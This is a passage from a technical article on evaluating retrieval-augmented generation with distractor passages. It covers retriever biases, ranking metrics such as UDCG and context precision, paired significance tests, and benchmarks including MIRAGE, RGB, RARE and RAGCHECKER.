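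| Brevity | Evidence sentence alone | Evidence sentence plus the rest of the article | Both |
| Repetition | Names the subject several times | Names the subject less often | Both |
| Combined | Short foil that repeats the subject's name | Evidence in the middle of unrelated sentences | Second only |

The retrievers scored the first document higher in the position, literal match, brevity and repetition tests. Both documents contain the answer in those four tests, so this preference is a bias but not an error. It becomes an error when a distractor has the favoured features and the gold passage lacks them, as in the combined test. For the Ubisoft question, the distractor gives the game's title twice and then a sentence on its mixed reviews. The gold passage has four sentences about Isa, a town in Nigeria, then the sentence that names Ubisoft, then the same four sentences again.

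Each of the eight retrievers chose the document containing the answer in under 10% of the 250 pairs. Contriever did so in 0.4% of pairs, and Dragon+, one of the best of the eight on ordinary search, in 1.2%. ColBERT, which compares the question and document word by word instead of as single vectors, reached 7.6%.

These figures describe a worst case. When Fayyaz and colleagues ran an ordinary search over about 106,000 passages from the same dataset, Dragon+ had a recall@10 of 0.63. The document containing the answer in the combined test is also unusual, because eight of its nine sentences are about a Nigerian town, and a single vector for the whole document will mostly represent the town. The researchers attribute the brevity bias to this kind of dilution. The result is therefore a stronger warning for a corpus of long passages that each cover several subjects than for one of short passages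 on single subjects.

They then measured the effect on the generator by giving GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o one document per question. With the answer-bearing document, the models were right 88.0% and 93.6% of the time. With the foil, they were slightly less accurate than with no document, since they sometimes replied that the document did not contain the information. A third version added a sentence to the foil naming the wrong publisher, Electronic Arts, which makes it a counterfactual passage. The researchers report that this version caused a 34% drop in accuracy compared with no document. Five of the six retrievers they tried on it ranked it above the evidence in every pair. A system that passes five or ten passages to its generator would lose less accuracy, because the evidence could still be among them.

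Besides accuracy, ColDeR uses the paired t-statistic, which is the average difference between the two documents' scores divided by the standard error of that difference. It is sensitive to small biases but easy to misread. In *Masking or Mitigating?*, Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) had a language model rephrase each question before the search. The average t-statistic across six retrievers and four biases roughly halved, from 8.72 to 4.02, even though the retrievers' scores became more strongly correlated with the position of the answer and with repetition. The researchers attribute the drop to rephrasing making the scores noisier, which increases the standard error and so lowers t. On the combined test, three retrievers had an accuracy of 0% to 2.0% before rephrasing and 0% to 3.6% after it.

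Another method, HyDE, did better. A language model writes an imaginary passage that answers the question, and the system searches with that passage. This raised the accuracy of one retriever, COCO-DR, from 2% to 20%, and to 26% when the researchers first trained the language model on the source article. A deployed system would not know which article contains the answer, so 20% is the more realistic figure.

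### Embedding models built on language models

Most of the retrievers in ColDeR are small models from before 2024. Newer embedding models adapted from large language models, such as Qwen3-Embedding, lead on ordinary search benchmarks (*A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*, 2026). Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues tested these newer models on 30 datasets in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026). They found that the models were more robust than older ones to typing errors and to passages engineered to rank highly, but still did worse when words in the question were replaced with synonyms.

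They do worse on pairwise tests. ReasonIR-8B, the only such model in ColDeR, had an accuracy of 8.0% on the combined test, the highest of the eight but far below chance. It may not represent the whole group, because its developers trained it for questions that require reasoning, and Li and colleagues found that models trained this way generalise less well than others.

*Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tests whether embedding models favour passages that mention an answer learned in training, even if those passages say something else about the subject. One question asks for the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy, an Indian politician. In the first test, one passage gives his citizenship as India and the other as Bulgaria. In the second, "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria" competes with "Mukul Roy died in India", which mentions the familiar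 answer but doesn't address the question.

| Retriever | First test: familiar answer scored higher | Second test: off-question passage with the familiar answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| DPR (2020) | 62.5% | 36.6% |
| Contriever | 72.3% | 38.2% |
| E5-large | 91.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 90.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 94.6% | 65.0% |

The models can be compared only loosely because the researchers tested each one on different examples, keeping only the pairs in which that model's own word predictions favoured the familiar answer. The pattern within each model is better evidence. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the off-question passage higher in 75.0% of the pairs where it favoured the familiar answer most strongly and in 55.0% of the rest.

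The second test is also unusual because it compares a distractor with what is usually a counterfactual passage. The Bulgaria passage would help a system no more than the one about Roy's death. The results also vary widely by relation. For questions about a product's manufacturer, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the off-question passage higher 99.2% of the time, but the substitute sentences include "is owned by", which often implies nearly the same thing. For questions about diplomatic relations, where the substitute sentence was about shared borders, it did so 0% of the time.

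The study still matters for distractor tests because it suggests that a retriever, like a generator, can benefit from memory. If the answer is famous, the gold passage may rank highly partly because it contains a name that the model already associates with the question. Running the generator with no passages shows which questions it can answer from memory, but there is no equivalent test for a ranking. A tester could instead replace the answer in the gold passage with an unfamiliar one of the same type and search again. A large fall in rank would mean that the original score depended partly on the model's memory.

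A paraphrase of the question is another hard distractor. In *Your Prompt Should Do More*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) added paraphrases to the passages that eight recent embedding models searched. These models accept an instruction, such as to retrieve the answer, along with the question. The instruction should steer them away from text that merely resembles the question, but similarity to the question could still outweigh it. On a set of science questions without the paraphrases, a string of random keystrokes was among the best-scoring instructions for one of the strongest models, so the usual benchmarks are a poor test of whether instructions work. Fine-tuning with paraphrases as negative examples improved the models substantially. The weakness could matter when searching forum threads or support tickets, which may contain many copies of a question and few answers.

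Position bias also persists in newer models. In *PosIR* (2026), most embedding models scored a document higher when the relevant text came early, and the bias grew with document length, but one strong model, NV-Embed-v2, favoured the end. The direction of the bias seems to come from the fine-tuning data, according to *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026). Because of position bias and some retrievers' preference for model-written text, a distractor can outrank the gold passage on form alone, so testers who write distractors should match the gold passage's length and vary where the answer appears.

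### More documents to search

A larger corpus makes the search harder even if nobody designs the new documents to mislead. Suppose one added document in 50,000 outranks the gold passage for a given question. Adding 195,000 documents would put about four more above it, matching the drop from third to seventh in the worked example.

Levy and colleagues measured this with LASAGNA, which lets researchers swap the method at one stage of a RAG pipeline and leave the others unchanged. The stages include cutting documents into passages, embedding, reranking and checking the answer. Their choices of method allowed 30,720 combinations, of which they ran 167, selected to separate the effect of each stage from the effects of pairs of stages. Because the labels apply to whole documents, they merged passages from the same document before computing nDCG@10.

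They found that the gains from different improvements overlap. The three changes that helped retrieval most when tested separately were adding a reranker, turning off a step that favours varied results, and prefixing each passage with information about its source document. Their individual gains add up to a 47% increase in nDCG@10 over the default pipeline, but a pipeline with all three changes gained only 17%. A retriever's score in one pipeline is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help in another.

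The scaling experiment tested four complete designs as the corpus grew in steps from 5,132 documents to 200,000. The added documents came from the same five collections as the originals, which cover biomedicine, finance, scientific claims, debate and general knowledge. The STANDARD design had the highest nDCG@10 at 5,000 and 15,000 documents. The BALANCED design was ahead from 25,000 onward, and at 200,000 its score was 13.7% higher than STANDARD's.

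STANDARD's score fell by a roughly constant amount each time the corpus doubled, while BALANCED's stayed nearly flat. Levy and colleagues credit BALANCED's extra steps, which are keeping more passages from the first search, dividing documents at several levels of detail, and merging related passages afterwards. The score fell most for the design with the smallest embedding model.

The reversal is statistically significant at 200,000 documents (p = 0.003) but not at 25,000 or 100,000, and it rests on at most 93 questions. The three repeated runs used the same added documents, so they don't show how much the result depends on which documents the researchers drew. Most of the added documents probably had little effect on any one question, because an abstract on nutrition, for example, is unlikely to outrank the right passage for a question about a company's shares. A corpus of 200,000 documents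 on one subject would be a harder test. False negatives among the added documents may also have affected the comparison. Still, the experiment gives good reason to repeat a comparison of retrievers at the size of the corpus they will search, because the retriever that scored best on 5,000 documents did not score best on 200,000.

### What ranking metrics leave out

Distractors lower recall, reciprocal rank and nDCG only by pushing a gold passage down the ranking. If the four passages about Nelson's other songs rank 4th to 7th, just below the gold passage, they don't affect any of these scores, although a generator given the top ten passages receives all four.

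Context precision sounds like the metric that would notice, but two different formulas have that name. *ragR* uses the rank-based version, which follows the popular evaluation framework RAGAS. A language model judges whether each retrieved passage is useful. If it finds n useful passages, at ranks r₁ to rₙ, the score is

$$\text{CP} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{1}{r_1} + \frac{2}{r_2} + \dots + \frac{n}{r_n}\right)$$

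Each fraction in the brackets is the share of useful passages among the results down to that rank. The proportion-based version, which the biomedical benchmark uses, is n divided by the number of passages retrieved. The table compares the versions for ten retrieved passages. In its first row, nine distractors follow one useful passage.

| Ranks of the useful passages | Rank-based | Proportion-based |
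|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 1 and 10 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The rank-based score measures whether useful passages come first, which matters to a person who reads from the top and stops early. The proportion-based score measures how much of the prompt is noise, so it is the better choice for a distractor test, as long as the tester states the formula.

Neither version distinguishes a harmless passage from a misleading one. Trappolini and colleagues showed why this matters by testing two idealised rerankers that each picked five of 25 retrieved passages. Both put passages with the answer first. One filled the remaining places by retrieval score, and the other filled them with the least distracting of the remaining passages. Llama-3.3-70B gave wrong answers to 9.5% of questions with the first selection and 3.0% with the second, while its correct answers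 rose from 78.4% to 80.2%. Most of the drop in wrong answers came from abstentions, since the model declined more often when no passage held the answer or misled it into guessing. Real rerankers tend to rank the more distracting passages higher.

Retrieval scores can also fail to reflect the quality of the final answer for reasons unrelated to distractors. Across matched pipelines in LASAGNA, nDCG@10 had essentially no correlation (r = −0.01) with faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports. The two need not correlate because an answer can be faithful to the wrong document.

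### A score that subtracts for distractors

Trappolini and colleagues designed a metric, Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain (UDCG), in which distractors count against the retriever. It counts the distracting effect of an irrelevant passage as a harm, and the same probability of answering as a benefit when the passage is relevant. The utility of a passage is

$$u(q,p) = R(q,p)\,\bigl(1 - p^{\text{LLM}}(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)\bigr)$$

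R is 1 if passage p is relevant to question q and −1 if it is not. The metric then combines the utilities of the k retrieved passages:

$$\text{UDCG} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{B - \gamma H}{k}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

B is the total utility of the relevant passages, and H is the total distracting effect of the irrelevant ones. The weight γ sets how much distraction counts, and the researchers found that 1/3 worked well across models and question sets. With that value, a passage that lacks the evidence but always leads the model to answer cancels a third of the credit for a perfect gold passage.

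In a hypothetical example, the gold passage has a utility of 0.95 and ranks first in every case, so nDCG is always 1.

| Retrieved passages | Value inside σ | UDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Gold + 4 passages with no distracting effect | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Gold + 4 weak distractors (0.10 each) | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Gold + 4 hard distractors (0.90 each) | −0.05 | 0.49 |

UDCG scores are hard to interpret. With γ = 1/3, the value inside σ lies between −1/3 and 1, so UDCG always falls between 0.42 and 0.73, and 0.6 is a good score. The formula also divides by k, so adding four completely harmless passages lowers the score more than replacing harmless distractors with hard ones does. UDCG is therefore best for comparing results with the same number of passages.

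To test the metric, the researchers built ten sets of five passages for each question, sampled from the top 25 search results. Half of the sets contained a relevant passage. They ranked the sets by outcome (right answers first, then abstentions, then wrong answers) and computed the Spearman correlation between this ranking and each metric's ranking. The table averages each model's correlations over five question sets. Precision here means proportion-based context precision.

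| Generator | nDCG | Precision | UDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.59 |

Over all models and question sets, the average correlation is 0.54 for nDCG and 0.64 for UDCG. The researchers report an average gain of 36% over nDCG, but the figures in their table work out to about 18%. Plain precision, which ignores order, averages 0.58, more than a third of the way from nDCG to UDCG. Order seems to matter little to these models in prompts of five passages. A second version of UDCG, with a separate trained weight for each position, did barely better than the simple one.

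Penalising distractors accounts for only part of the remaining improvement. On Natural Questions, removing the penalty (γ = 0) lowered the correlation by 0.025 on average, a little under half of UDCG's lead over precision. The rest comes from replacing yes-or-no relevance with the probability that the model can use the passage. The test also favours every metric that relies on relevance labels, because the researchers counted an answer as correct only if the retrieved set contained a relevant passage, so a right answer from memory without one counted as wrong.

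*Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) proposes an alternative score that also ignores order. It divides the value of the retrieved set by the value of the best set of the same size available for the question, so 1 always means that the retriever could not have done better. This score is easier to interpret than UDCG, which has a narrow range, but someone must grade the available passages from 1 to 5.

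A retriever's UDCG score also depends on the generator, because the utilities come from it. The *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage, for example, would subtract 25 times as much from the value inside σ with Falcon-3-3B as with Llama-3.3-70B. Testers who compare retrievers by UDCG need to use the same generator throughout and report which one they used.

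## Scoring the generator with and without distractors

A retriever's score evaluates the passages that go into the prompt. The simplest score for the generator is the drop in accuracy from the gold-only condition to the mixed condition.

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, used this score on 144 questions whose answers change over time. GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% correctly with only the gold evidence and 64.6% with outdated web pages added. Accuracy was 55.6% when the added pages also included some that missed a requirement of the question, such as a page on the American record for a question about the world record. It fell to 34.0% when the researchers added passages containing false claims and hid the pages' web addresses, but that condition also tests how the model handles contradictions.

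### Gains can hide losses

The model answered 102 of 144 questions correctly (70.8%) without the outdated pages and 93 (64.6%) with them, a net loss of nine. This difference does not show how many individual answers changed. The table gives two hypothetical ways to get a net loss of nine.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right with gold only, wrong with distractors | 9 | 20 |
| Wrong with gold only, right with distractors | 0 | 11 |
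| Net loss | 9 | 9 |
| p-value, unpaired test | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| p-value, paired test | 0.004 | 0.15 |

In the first case, the distractors only caused losses. In the second, 31 answers changed, and the losses and gains were close enough to even that chance could explain the difference. An unpaired test gives the same result for both cases because it treats the two conditions as separate groups of questions. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) reports that long-context studies often use such tests even though they ask the same questions at every length. Using an unpaired test here reduces statistical power and violates the test's assumption that the observations are independent.

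The paired alternative for right-or-wrong answers is the exact McNemar test, which uses only the questions whose result changed. If b answers went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, and the distractors had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed:

$$p = \min\left(1,\; 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i}\,\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}\right)$$

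With nine losses and no gains, p = 2 × 1/512 = 0.004. The smallest number of changes that can give a p-value below 0.05 is six, all in the same direction.

Lee and colleagues report the number of gains and losses next to each accuracy difference. Two of their passage-selection methods scored 36.2% and 36.4% but differed on 33 of 497 questions, 17 favouring one method and 16 the other. The paper also gives a confidence interval from a paired bootstrap, which resamples the questions 10,000 times and recalculates the difference each time. The bootstrap and an exact test can disagree when few answers change. In one comparison with four losses and no gains, the bootstrap interval excluded zero but the exact test gave p = 0.125, so the interval alone would have overstated the evidence.

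Some answers change even when the passages stay the same. Lee and colleagues replaced Mistral-7B's single answer to each question with the most common of three sampled answers to the same prompt. On 500 questions, seven answers went from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. A tester can measure this background rate by running the gold-only condition twice with the same settings as the main test.

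Comparing two generators' losses requires testing the difference between them. Lee and colleagues found that one method of scoring documents improved accuracy by 9.8 points when the added passages supported a wrong answer, and by 5.8 points when they came from other questions. Both gains were statistically reliable, but the 95% interval for the difference between them ran from −1.2 to 9.0 points. This interval includes zero, so the study does not show that the method helps more with one kind of passage. When many models or conditions are compared, some differences will also look significant by chance. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction to account for this, which sets a stricter threshold for the smallest p-values.

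Reading the changed answers also shows what went wrong. Chen and colleagues read the wrong answers that models gave with noisy documents and found three common causes. Sometimes the evidence was far from the words that linked it to the question, sometimes the model repeated a rumour, such as an early guess at the name of Apple's headset, and sometimes it confused two similar quantities. Asked for Tesla's revenue in the first quarter of 2022, a model gave the revenue from cars alone, $16.86 billion, instead of the total of $18.76 billion.

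### MIRAGE and its eight outcomes

MIRAGE sorts each question by the generator's results in the no-context, gold-only and mixed conditions. To build it, Park and colleagues took over 500,000 question-answer pairs from five datasets and matched 61,165 to Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into chunks of 330 tokens and retrieved five chunks per question by article title. One language model labelled whether each chunk supported the answer. Another, Llama-3.1-8B, answered the questions with and without the chunks, and the researchers kept the questions it got right only with a chunk. This left 7,560 questions and 37,800 chunks. Three people checked 500 of the chunks and agreed with the automatic labels about 95% of the time.

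Because the chunks come from a title search, many distractors are about a namesake or another part of the same article. For a question about the occupation of John Mayne, a Scottish printer, journalist and poet, two chunks describe John Dawson Mayne, and one model given all five chunks answered "British Lawyer". Some questions have several supporting chunks, though, and the few with five have no distractors in their "mixed" prompts.

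The model can answer each question correctly or incorrectly in each of the three conditions, which gives eight possible outcomes. Park and colleagues group these outcomes into pairs.

| No context | Gold only | Mixed | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Noise vulnerability |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Noise vulnerability |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Context acceptability |
| Right | Right | Right | Context acceptability |
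| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Context insensitivity |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Context insensitivity |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Context misinterpretation |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Context misinterpretation |

Each metric is the share of all questions that fall in its two rows, so the four metrics add up to 1. Noise vulnerability and context acceptability together equal gold-only accuracy. Noise vulnerability counts only the questions that go from right to wrong when distractors are added, so it equals the drop in accuracy plus the share of questions that go from wrong to right.

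The grouping ignores the no-context answer when the gold-only answer is right, so context acceptability includes questions that the model may have answered from memory. When the gold-only answer is wrong, the grouping ignores the mixed answer. In one example, a model misread a gold passage about the population of the village of Cunter but gave the right age group when it saw all five chunks, which is the more realistic condition. MIRAGE still counts this as context insensitivity.

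The table shows accuracy when each model received the same five chunks per question.

| Model | No context | Gold only | Mixed | Drop in points, gold only to mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 6.6 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 8.8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 15.8 | 87.6 | 80.3 | 7.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 7.4 | 90.2 | 83.7 | 6.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.0 | 91.0 | 87.3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 45.8 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 3.7 |

The GPT models' scores fell the least, but these models also knew far more answers without any passage. The filter may have added to that difference, because it removed questions that a Llama model could answer without a passage, not those that a GPT model could. The gold-only scores are high partly because the filter kept only questions that an eight-billion-parameter model could answer from a chunk.

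Park and colleagues report the four metrics for a different test, in which a retriever chose the chunks for the mixed condition. GPT-4o's noise vulnerability was 35.7% with one chunk from Contriever and 15.4% with one from NV-Embed-v2, a stronger retriever. A prompt with one chunk cannot mix evidence with distractors, so most of this measured vulnerability probably comes from missing evidence. With five chunks, the figures fell to 22.7% and 10.6%. Retrieving more chunks adds distractors but also makes the prompt more likely to include the gold passage.

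Each model's context insensitivity and misinterpretation stayed the same whichever retriever the researchers used. The definitions guarantee this, because neither metric uses the mixed answer, the only answer the retriever affects. The result is therefore not evidence for the researchers' conclusion that using context properly depends only on the language model.

### When the better generator gets the worse score

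The denominator of noise vulnerability counts every question, including those the generator could not answer even when given only the gold passage. This can make a weak generator look robust, because it has fewer right answers to lose.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with gold only | 900 | 500 |
| Of those, wrong with distractors | 90 | 80 |
| Noise vulnerability | 90/1,000 = 0.09 | 80/1,000 = 0.08 |
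| Context acceptability | 810/1,000 = 0.81 | 420/1,000 = 0.42 |
| Loss among answerable questions | 90/900 = 10% | 80/500 = 16% |

Noise vulnerability favours B, although B loses a larger share of the questions it could answer and gets about half as many right in both conditions. The last row corrects for this by dividing by the number of questions that the generator answered correctly with the gold passage alone:

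$$\text{loss among answerable questions} = \frac{\text{noise vulnerability}}{\text{noise vulnerability} + \text{context acceptability}}$$

MIRAGE's published figures contain a milder case. With one chunk from Contriever, Llama-2-7B had a lower noise vulnerability than Qwen2-7B (47.6% against 51.1%), but it lost a larger share of the answerable questions (57.4% against 56.7%). The same reversal occurs with one chunk from each of the other four retrievers, though the gaps are small.

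The corrected figure can mislead too, because it covers a different set of questions for each generator. A's 900 probably include many hard questions that B could not answer, and distractors may be more likely to disrupt answers to hard questions. A fairer comparison uses only the questions that both generators answered correctly with the gold passage alone. If all 500 of B's questions are among A's 900, and A answers 30 of them incorrectly once distractors are added, A's loss rate is 6% and B's is 16%.

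If questions are selected because the generator answered them correctly in a single gold-only run, some of those answers will have been lucky guesses. The generator may miss the same questions on the next run, with or without distractors. Repeating the gold-only run shows how much of the loss in accuracy would occur without distractors.

### RGB's accuracy and rejection rates

RGB, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, measures noise robustness as accuracy at a given share of noisy documents, from 0 to 0.8, without subtracting accuracy at zero noise. A high score can therefore come from strong reading ability as well as from resistance to noise, so readers have to compare it with the score at zero noise. On ordinary English questions, ChatGPT scored 96.3% with no noisy documents and 94.0% when two of the five documents were noisy. On questions with two parts, such as who won the Most Valuable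 Player award at both the 2022 and 2023 Super Bowls, its accuracy fell from 55% to 34%. Most of the gap between the two kinds of question was present even without noise.

The negative-rejection score covers prompts in which every document is noisy. The instructions give the model a fixed sentence to use when the documents lack the answer, and the rejection rate is the share of replies that contain it. Because models often decline in their own words, Chen and colleagues also had ChatGPT judge whether each reply was a refusal. The table shows both rates for four of the six models on the English questions.

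| Model | Fixed sentence | Judged by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 31.0% | 35.7% |
| ChatGPT | 24.7% | 45.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 17.0% | 33.3% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 10.3% | 41.3% |

Qwen-7B-Chat has the highest rate by the first rule and the third highest by the second. The first rule partly measures whether a model copies a sentence exactly, and the second depends on a judge that also graded its own replies. A model that refused every question would score 100% by either rule.

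Two details of the benchmark affect comparisons between studies. According to its code page, *An implementation for Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the program reports both scores as "all_rate", which is accuracy when the noise rate is below 1 and the rejection rate when it equals 1. In March 2024 the researchers also released corrected data, in which they had removed or added some documents and changed some answers. Researchers still use RGB, as in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026), so studies should state which version of the data they used.

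### Robustness as never getting worse

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, use passages as a retriever returns them, without labelling any as gold or distractor. They took 1,500 questions from three datasets and gave 11 models between 5 and 100 Wikipedia passages, in the retriever's order, in reverse and shuffled. With f(q, k, o) as the score for question q with k passages in order o, and f(q, 0) as the score with none, their three measures are

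$$\text{no-degradation rate} = \frac{1}{Z_1}\sum_{q,k,o} \mathbf{1}\left[f(q,k,o) \ge f(q,0)\right]$$

$$\text{size robustness} = \frac{1}{Z_2}\sum_{q,o}\sum_{i>1} \mathbf{1}\left[f(q,k_i,o) \ge f(q,k_j,o) \text{ for all } j<i\right]$$

$$\text{order robustness} = \frac{1}{Z_3}\sum_{q,k}\left(1 - 2\sigma_o[f(q,k,o)]\right)$$

Each Z is the number of terms in its sum, the bracketed conditions count as 1 when true and 0 when false, and σ is the standard deviation across the three orders. The first measure is the share of cases in which retrieval did not turn a right answer into a wrong one. The second is the share in which the model did at least as well as it had with any smaller number of passages. The third measures how consistent the results are across orders.

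Suppose a model gets a question wrong with no passages, right with 5, wrong with 10, and right with 25, 50, 75 and 100. It passes all six no-degradation checks, because its answer without passages was already wrong, and four of the five size checks. If it is right in two of the three passage orders at one size, σ is 0.47 and the corresponding term of order robustness is only 0.06. With right-or-wrong scoring, order robustness is therefore close to the share of cases in which all three orders gave the same result.

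All 11 models scored over 80% on the geometric mean of the three measures, and GPT-4o and o3-mini passed 90%. The scores measure consistency regardless of whether the answers are correct, so a model that answered "I don't know" every time would score 100% on all three measures. Cao and colleagues therefore plot robustness against accuracy.

The no-degradation rate also favours models that answer few questions correctly without retrieval. A model that answers 20% correctly could get all of those wrong with retrieval and still score 80%. Cao and colleagues found that larger models sometimes had lower rates than smaller ones, which they attribute to the larger models' greater knowledge setting a higher baseline for retrieval to match. Mistral Large beat o3-mini without retrieval, but with passages it scored below both o3-mini and its own no-retrieval result. Its answers were worse with retrieval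 than without on about 14% of the questions.

The researchers then added the model's own draft answer, written without passages, to the prompt. This consistently raised robustness but seemed to limit the highest accuracy models could reach with retrieval. A generator can thus improve its robustness score by relying more on memory and gaining less from the passages.

### Scores that depend on what the model already knows

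In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) first ask a model each question without passages, then use the result to decide what counts as a robust response. If the model was right, it must still answer correctly whatever passage it receives. If it was wrong, it must answer correctly when the passage contains the answer and otherwise say that the information is not available. The benchmark has 48,322 questions on financial, economic and policy documents, and the researchers tested models on 6,000 of them.

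RARE reports four scores, each the share of responses that meet these rules. The query score covers altered questions, such as ones with typing errors, paired with the original gold passage. The document score covers the original question paired with a passage that has been reworded or had the answer removed. The retrieval score uses the top three passages from several embedding models, and the overall score averages over all combinations of questions and passages. The table gives results for four of the nine models.

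| Model | Overall | Query | Document | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 | 0.549 | 0.472 | 0.337 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.542 | 0.627 | 0.506 | 0.542 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.566 | 0.586 | 0.499 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.542 | 0.645 | 0.438 | 0.576 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that document robustness is the weakest point for every model, but two of the nine, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, had their lowest scores on retrieval. None of the scores subtracts a gold-only baseline, so a model that cannot answer a question even from an unaltered gold passage counts as not robust. GPT-4.1 had the highest query score, but it still failed about 35% of the query cases with the evidence in the prompt. The scoring rule may also accept some wrong answers, because it only requires an answer's embedding to have a cosine similarity above 0.9 to the reference, and two sentences about a company's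 revenue could pass that threshold with different figures.

Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, leaves out the questions that a model does not already know. The parametric override rate is the share of questions answered correctly without retrieval that the model gets wrong with retrieval:

$$\text{POR}_c = \frac{|\{q : \text{right without retrieval, wrong in condition } c\}|}{|\{q : \text{right without retrieval}\}|}$$

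The override rate's denominator includes only questions whose answers the model knows, which fixes the weakness in the no-degradation rate. A model that knows 20% of the answers and loses all of them when distractors are added has a no-degradation rate of 80% but an override rate of 100%.

Yigit-Sert tested the measure on 100 questions about common misconceptions. GPT-4o answered 74 of them correctly without retrieval. Yigit-Sert then added three passages to each prompt, some from Wikipedia and some written by a model to contradict the right answer.

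| Passages in the prompt | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 from Wikipedia | 0.378 | 0.417 |
| 2 from Wikipedia, 1 counterfactual | 0.419 | 0.479 |
| 1 from Wikipedia, 2 counterfactual | 0.459 | 0.583 |
| 3 counterfactual | 0.568 | 0.563 |

For GPT-4o these rates correspond to 28, 31, 34 and 42 lost answers out of 74, so two-thirds of the losses in the worst condition already occurred with Wikipedia passages alone. Yigit-Sert suggests that those passages, which came from an automatic search, may have been noisy or incomplete. The Wikipedia condition is therefore closer to a distractor test than the others are, although nobody checked whether each passage contained the answer. The Llama figures fit 48 known questions, not the 49 given in the text, and the small fall in the last row is one question.

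Accuracy across all 100 questions varied significantly with the passages for both models, according to a Cochran's Q test, which extends the McNemar test to more than two conditions. A model does better on the override rate when it keeps the correct answers it gives without retrieval. The metric does not count correct answers to questions that the model can answer only with retrieval, which are the main reason to use retrieval.

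### What counts as a good response without the gold passage

The scores differ most when the prompt contains no evidence, for example when the Willie Nelson question comes with only the *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage. The model may abstain or name the wrong film, whether or not it knows the right one. "Knew" in the table means that the model answered correctly with no passages.

| Score | Knew, abstains | Knew, gives the wrong film | Did not know, abstains | Did not know, gives the wrong film |
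|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB rejection rate | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| No-degradation rate | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| RARE | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Parametric override rate | Fail | Fail | Not counted | Not counted |

A model that knows the film and answers "Honeysuckle Rose" from memory would pass under every scoring rule except RGB's, which requires a refusal. That rule suits a system that must answer only from its documents, while RARE's suits a general assistant. The prompt has to match the scoring rule, because a model told to use only the passages would fail RARE's test by following its instructions.

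When the gold passage is present, all these benchmarks count an abstention as a wrong answer. Suppose two generators both fall from 900 right answers to 810 when the tester adds distractors. One gives 90 wrong answers taken from the distractors, and the other abstains 90 times. They get the same score, but only the first misleads its users. Recording each response as right, wrong or abstained shows this difference. The tester can then run the paired test twice, once on whether each answer was right and once on whether it was wrong. Both generators would show a loss of right answers, but only the first would show a rise in wrong ones.

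## Tracing an answer to the passage it came from

Counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions do not show whether the model copied a wrong answer from a distractor or made it up. Long answers are harder to trace, because one reply can mix right and wrong statements from different passages.

### Scoring one claim at a time

The tool in *RAGCHECKER* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) scores each statement in an answer separately. A language model splits the system's answer and the reference answer into claims, short statements that can be checked one by one. A language model then decides whether the reference answer supports each claim in the system's answer, and whether each retrieved passage does. It also checks the reference answer's claims against the passages and the system's answer. A passage counts as relevant if it supports at least one claim in the reference answer, so the tester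 does not have to label gold passages in advance.

Suppose a system reads the gold passage for the Willie Nelson question and the milder distractor about Nelson's other songs, then writes a long answer. The reference answer claims that the song is in *Honeysuckle Rose*, that Nelson wrote it, and that he starred in the film. The table sorts the five claims in an invented example answer.

| Claim in the answer | In the reference answer? | Supporting passage | Category |
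|---|---|---|---|
| The song is in *Honeysuckle Rose* | Yes | Gold | Correct and supported |
| The song reached No. 20 on the Billboard Hot 100 | No | Gold | Relevant noise |
| Nelson's "Always on My Mind" is in *The Soldier* | No | Distractor | Irrelevant noise |
| Nelson starred in *Honeysuckle Rose* | Yes | None | Self-knowledge |
| The song won an Academy Award | No | None | Hallucination |

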